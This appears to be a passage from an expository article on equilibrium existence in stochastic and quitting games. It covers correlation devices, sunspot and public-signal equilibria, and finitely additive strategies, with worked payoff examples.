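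The three-player theorem covers only absorbing games, which have one non-absorbing state. Solan and Vieille list it among the results for absorbing games that researchers have not managed to extend to stochastic games in general.

A four-player quitting game without approximate equilibria would have to fail every known sufficient condition for their existence. Some player would have to do no better by quitting alone than if nobody ever quit, or do better by quitting with someone else than by quitting alone. The matrix of payoffs when one player quits alone would have to be a Q-matrix. The game also could not have stationary ε-equilibria for every ε, or a suitable absorption path.

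## What can be proved for every game if the solution concept is relaxed?

Every finite stochastic game, with any number of players, has a uniform equilibrium payoff if the players receive suitable random signals from outside the game. *Correlated Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Solan and Vieille, 2002) proves this for private signals sent to each player at every stage. Simpler signals are enough for some classes of games. Other general theorems need no signals, but they either guarantee an equilibrium only from some point in play onward or allow strategies that nobody could carry out stage by stage.

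### Kinds of signal

A *correlation device* is a random mechanism that sends signals to the players. Players may base their actions on the signals, which do not otherwise affect payoffs or transitions. An equilibrium with signals is an ordinary equilibrium of the larger game that includes the device.

| Concept | Who sees the signal | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Sunspot equilibrium | Everyone sees the same signal | At every stage |
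| Correlated equilibrium | Each player sees only her own | Once, before play |
| Extensive-form correlated equilibrium | Each player sees only her own | At every stage |

The other two kinds of device are special cases of the last, in which the device sends everyone the same signal or sends nothing after the start. Solan and Vieille's theorem uses an *autonomous* device, whose signals may depend on its earlier signals but not on states or actions.

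Authors use these names differently. Munk and Solan use "sunspot" as in the table, while Neyman uses it for a single public signal before play. Nowak calls equilibria with new signals in every period "a kind of extensive-form correlated equilibrium".

### Why the timing of a signal matters

Solan (2000), in *Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, gives a two-stage example:

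| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Center | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1: Bottom** | go to stage 2 | 0, 0 | 1, −4 |

At stage 2, only Player 2 moves, and she chooses between the payoffs (3, −1) and (0, −2). The only equilibrium payoff is (1, 0), and private signals before play do not change this.

Suppose a device always recommends Left to Player 2, and privately recommends Top to Player 1 with probability 0.6 and Bottom with probability 0.4. If play reaches stage 2, the device tells Player 2 what it recommended to Player 1. She chooses (3, −1) if he obeyed and (0, −2) if he did not.

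If the device recommends Top, Player 1 gets 1 by obeying and 0 by choosing Bottom. If it recommends Bottom, he gets 3 by obeying and 1 by choosing Top. Player 2 expects 0.2 from Left, 0 from Center and −0.4 from Right. So both obey, and their expected payoffs are (1.8, 0.2), which is better for both than (1, 0).

Player 2 has to learn of a Top recommendation after the first stage and before the second. If she learned of it before the first stage, she would choose Right and get 2. If she never learned of it, Player 1 could always choose Bottom and get 3.

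### How the proof for every finite game works

Solan and Vieille first find a strategy profile in which no player could gain more than ε by deviating if the others noticed every deviation immediately and punished it forever. They then use a device that makes every deviation visible at the next stage.

To see why players need the device, suppose that a player is meant to toss a fair coin to choose between action A, after which she expects 5, and action B, after which she expects 2. After either action, the others could hold her to 2. If she tosses the coin herself, she can choose A regardless of the result, and nobody can prove that she cheated. Statistical tests catch players who cheat often, but she may face this choice only once.

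The device can instead toss the coin, tell her the result privately, and announce it to everyone at the next stage. If she chooses A when the device recommended B, the others punish her and she gets 2, so she gains nothing. An autonomous device cannot observe the history, so at each stage it draws a recommendation for every history that could have occurred. The players know the actual history and follow the recommendation for it.

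The device can also coordinate punishments. For each player i, it sends everyone else the same list of random bits before play. If player i deviates, the others can use these secret bits to act as a single player. For example, suppose Player 1 chooses heads or tails and gets 0 if two other players both choose the opposite side, and 1 otherwise. Those two can't hold her expected payoff below 3/4 by randomizing independently, but they can hold it to 1/2 by sharing a secret coin toss and both choosing the side it shows.

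Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions*, give a short proof that covers games with finitely many players and actions, countably many states, and any bounded Borel-measurable payoffs. It relies on a function D, based on Martin's work on zero-sum games, which gives each player i a number Dᵢ(h) after every history h. These numbers have three properties:

- Dᵢ(h) is at most her minmax value after h, and at most ε below it.
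- Consider the one-shot game in which her payoff is the expected value of Dᵢ at the next stage. Her minmax value in that game is at least Dᵢ(h).
- If a profile always gives her at least her minmax value in these one-shot games, then after every history h her expected payoff in the actual game is at least Dᵢ(h).

Let the players use a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game after each history. A Nash equilibrium gives everyone at least their minmax value, so the third property applies to all players. Now suppose that the device recommends action a to player i, and she considers action b instead. Then

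her expected payoff from a
≥ E[Dᵢ at the next stage | a]
≥ E[Dᵢ at the next stage | b]
≥ E[her minmax value at the next stage | b] − ε.

The second inequality holds because a is a best reply in the one-shot game. The last line equals her payoff from deviating and being punished, minus ε, so she can gain little more than ε by deviating.

In this construction, the recommendations to different players are independent, and so are the punishers' actions. The players need the device only to verify how others randomize. Joint randomization and coordinated punishment can add equilibrium payoffs, but this existence proof doesn't use them.

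Mashiah-Yaakovi had already proved the general result in 2015. It covers only the infinite game, whereas Solan and Vieille's equilibria for long-run averages also work over all long finite horizons. Neyman uses Solan and Vieille's theorem to show that the strategies can also vary continuously with the players' time preferences.

Solan proves that the set of equilibrium payoffs with an autonomous device stays the same if the players can also send messages to one another or to the device. With at least four players and finitely many actions, the players can replace the device by exchanging private messages at every stage. If each player's minmax value is the same after every history, a signal before play is enough.

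### What remains true without signals

The strategy profile built from D gives every player at least her minmax value, up to ε, in every subgame. It need not be an equilibrium, because a player may gain by cheating undetectably. But its existence answers a question that Simon asked in 2016, by showing that the payoffs in a three-player game cannot always add up to zero if every player's minmax value is positive. For small ε, such a profile would give all three players positive expected payoffs.

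Flesch and Solan also prove that, for every ε > 0, some history leads to a subgame with an ordinary ε-equilibrium. For long-run averages and finitely many states, this means that an ε-equilibrium exists from at least one initial state, which Vieille had already proved. This gives little information about absorbing games, since any absorbing state qualifies. The theorem does not show that the players can reach such a subgame by equilibrium play from their given initial state.

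A subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, a single strategy profile that is an ε-equilibrium in every subgame, also need not exist when ε is small. Flesch and Solan cite a 2014 example of a game without one.

### One private signal before play

Solan and Vohra (1999), in *Correlated Equilibrium, Public Signalling and Absorbing Games*, prove that every absorbing game, with any number of players, has a uniform correlated equilibrium payoff, using signals sent only before play begins.

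The three-player quitting game from 1997, in which the players can reach an equilibrium by taking turns, illustrates the method. The device chooses one player at random, then privately signals her to quit at the first stage and the other two never to quit. The chosen player gets 1 by quitting and 0 if she never quits. Each of the others expects 3/2, because the chosen player's quitting is equally likely to give her 3 or 0. She would expect only 1/2 if she also quit at the first stage. Nobody gains by disobeying, and each player expects 4/3 before the device chooses.

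The plan fails if Players 1 and 2 each get 2 per stage while everyone continues, since neither would then want to quit. The others must be able to punish a chosen player who disobeys, but they would behave differently if they knew in advance who the chosen player was. In this game, each player has one *punisher*, whose quitting alone gives her 0. The device therefore gives everyone a secret stage at which to quit:

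- The chosen player gets a random stage from 1 to 10,000.
- Her punisher gets a random stage from 10,001 to 20,000.
- The third player gets a stage that is 1 to 50 stages after the punisher's.

A player who receives the number 14,000 knows that she is not the chosen player, but not whether she is the punisher, so she can't tell which of the other two is supposed to quit first and does best to wait. The chosen player knows that someone will punish her if she doesn't quit, but not when, so she obeys.

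In other absorbing games, some players have several actions that let play continue and can use them to send messages. For example, the device can give Players 2 and 3 a password, which Player 1 also receives unless he is the chosen quitter. If nobody quits by the deadline, Player 1 must spell out the password with his actions. If he was the chosen quitter, he has to guess it, and his chance of guessing a password of 20 random binary choices is about one in a million.

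The main difficulty in the general proof is finding probabilities for choosing the quitter that give every player a high enough payoff while ensuring that the others can punish anyone the device might choose. Solan and Vohra derive these probabilities from limits of discounted equilibria with capped payoffs, as in Solan's three-player proof. According to Solan and Vieille, nobody has extended the theorem to all stochastic games.

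### Public signals

Public signals let players choose between equilibria by lottery. In the 1997 game, the equilibrium payoffs without signals lie on the edges of a triangle. If the players use a public signal to pick at random who takes the first turn, each expects 4/3, which puts the payoff vector inside the triangle.

Signals at every stage are even more useful. If only player i may quit today, she is willing to randomize only if quitting and continuing give her the same expected payoff. Without signals, a single continuation equilibrium must give her that payoff, but a public signal tomorrow allows it to be an average over several equilibria, because she decides whether to quit before seeing the signal.

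Solan and Solan use this freedom to prove that every quitting game has a sunspot ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. In the cases where their proof uses signals, at most one player at a time may quit, and the signals so far determine which player this is and her probability of quitting. *Sunspot Equilibrium in General Quitting Games* (2018) extends the theorem to positive recursive games in which players may have several continue and quit actions.

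Munk and Solan add two classes of positive recursive absorbing games. In *spotted* games, any two non-absorbing action profiles (those that let play continue) differ in the actions of at least two players. *L-shaped* games have exactly three non-absorbing profiles, as in the waiting-and-pushing example, and players may also have actions that end the game whatever the others do. The December 2025 theorem without signals does not cover spotted games, because each non-absorbing profile in them is by itself a rectangular component.

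Munk and Solan describe their work as part of a project to prove that every stochastic game has a uniform sunspot ε-equilibrium. In a 2025 companion paper, Solan and Vieille prove that every positive recursive stochastic game, with any number of non-absorbing states, has an undiscounted equilibrium payoff if the players observe public signals. In 2002 they had proved existence for the same class with a *stationary* device, which draws its signals from the same distribution at every stage but may send different signals to different players.

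### Outside information instead of a device

Players in a stopping game can use the chance events they observe as a public lottery. Simon and colleagues prove that a stopping game with any number of players has an ordinary ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0 if its information is *conditionally atomless*. This means that, at every stage, the events still to come can generate a uniformly distributed random number that is independent of everything the players know so far. (The largest payoff in absolute value must also have a finite expected value.)

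Suppose the players see a fair coin toss at every stage and want to choose one of three players at random. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, so the players can assign 341 outcomes to Player 1, 341 to Player 2 and 342 to Player 3. More tosses bring the probabilities closer to equal. A biased coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 also works. But the condition fails if the probability of heads is 1/2 at the first toss, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. After ten tosses, the players are very unlikely to see heads again, so they can't use later tosses as a lottery.

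Before applying this idea, Simon and colleagues simplify the game so that every possible set of payoffs keeps recurring. A player whom the lottery selects can therefore wait for her best opportunity to stop alone. The payoffs from these best opportunities form a matrix like the one for quitting games. After removing players who would rather let others stop, there are two cases:

- If the matrix is close to a Q-matrix, the players follow Solan and Solan's sunspot construction and use blocks of observed events in place of the signals.
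- Otherwise, the proof divides time into long periods, finds an approximate equilibrium for a game that restarts after each period, and joins these equilibria together.

Only the first case needs the condition on information. With three players, a rotation like the one in the 1997 game can replace the lottery, so every three-player stopping game has ε-equilibria. The theorem does not cover quitting games with four or more players, because those games have no outside events for the players to observe.

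The result also depends on time being discrete. Simon and colleagues cite a 2005 example by Laraki, Solan and Vieille, a three-player stopping game in continuous time that has no approximate equilibrium even though its payoffs are constant. Shared information would not give this game one.

*Dispensing with public randomization* (2021) uses a related idea for discounted games. The players base their actions on a random move by nature that affects payoffs, instead of on a public signal that doesn't affect them. The proof keeps the expected payoff of each first-period action profile unchanged.

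### Finitely additive strategies

*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) proves that every game with bounded payoffs has a Nash equilibrium in finitely additive mixed strategies. The sets of players and actions may be infinite, and the payoffs need not be continuous. The theorem applies to stochastic games if each complete plan for the game is treated as a single action.

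Ordinary probabilities are *countably additive*, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes 1, 2, 3, … add up to the probability that one of them occurs. *Finite additivity* requires this only for finitely many outcomes. A finitely additive strategy can therefore choose a whole number with probability 1 even though it chooses each number with probability 0. For any given number, such as 1,000, the chosen number is then larger with probability 1.

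In Everett's coin game, such a strategy gives Player 2 the exact equilibrium that she otherwise lacks. She guesses tails until some stage k and then guesses heads, where k is later than any given stage with probability 1. If Player 1 ever hides tails, she guesses correctly the first time he does. If he always hides heads, she wins at stage k. She therefore wins with probability 1 against each of his plans.

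But she can't carry out this strategy stage by stage. The probability that she guesses heads within the first n stages is 0 for every n, so she would guess tails at every stage. Player 1 could then hide heads forever and never pay.

Everett's game also has ordinary ε-equilibria. Khan and colleagues show that if a game has ordinary ε-equilibria for every ε > 0, the finitely additive limits of these ε-equilibria are exact equilibria. The converse fails in the game where two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins 1 from the lower.

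Any ordinary strategy in this game chooses a number below some N with probability at least 0.99, so the other player can win at least 99 percent of the time by choosing N. In an ε-equilibrium with small ε, both players would need an average payoff of almost 1, which is impossible because their payoffs add up to zero. If strategies need only be finitely additive, both players can choose numbers that exceed any given number with probability 1. A player who deviates to a particular number then loses for certain, so she gains nothing.

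The payoff when both players use such strategies is harder to define because it depends on the order of averaging. If we fix Player 1's number and average over Player 2's, Player 2 always wins, while the reverse order makes Player 1 always win. Fubini's theorem rules this out for ordinary probabilities, but the theorem fails here. We can instead take limits of finite games, but the limiting payoff depends on which finite games we use. If both players may choose from 1 to n, they both choose n and tie, but if Player 2 may also choose n + 1, she wins.

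*A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) gives an example of a game that has no ordinary equilibrium and in which every finitely additive equilibrium has a payoff of 0 for both players.

Khan and colleagues' definition of equilibrium requires only that no player gain by deviating to a single action. For ordinary strategies, this also rules out gains from mixed deviations, because their payoffs are averages of the payoffs from single actions. When Fubini's theorem fails, a mixed deviation can be profitable even if no single action is.

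The finite approximations also show why the theorem does not produce an ordinary ε-equilibrium. In each approximation, the players choose from a finite list of actions, and Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium that deters deviations to actions on that list. Every action is eventually on the list, so the limit deters each deviation individually. But an ordinary ε-equilibrium must deter all deviations at once, and none of the approximations has to do so. In the number game, for example, a player can always beat the equilibrium for the numbers from 1 to n by naming n + 1.

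In a quitting game, a plan is either a stage at which to quit or a decision never to quit. The theorem therefore guarantees a finitely additive equilibrium for every four-player quitting game, but in that equilibrium a player may quit with probability 1 even though the probability of quitting by any given stage is 0.

Finitely additive equilibria can be connected with ordinary ε-equilibria under extra conditions. According to *Existence of equilibria in countable games* (2012), Marinacci made such a connection in 1997. But Khan and colleagues note that the games meeting his condition are equivalent to games with compact action sets and continuous payoffs, for which Glicksberg had already proved in 1952 that ordinary equilibria exist.
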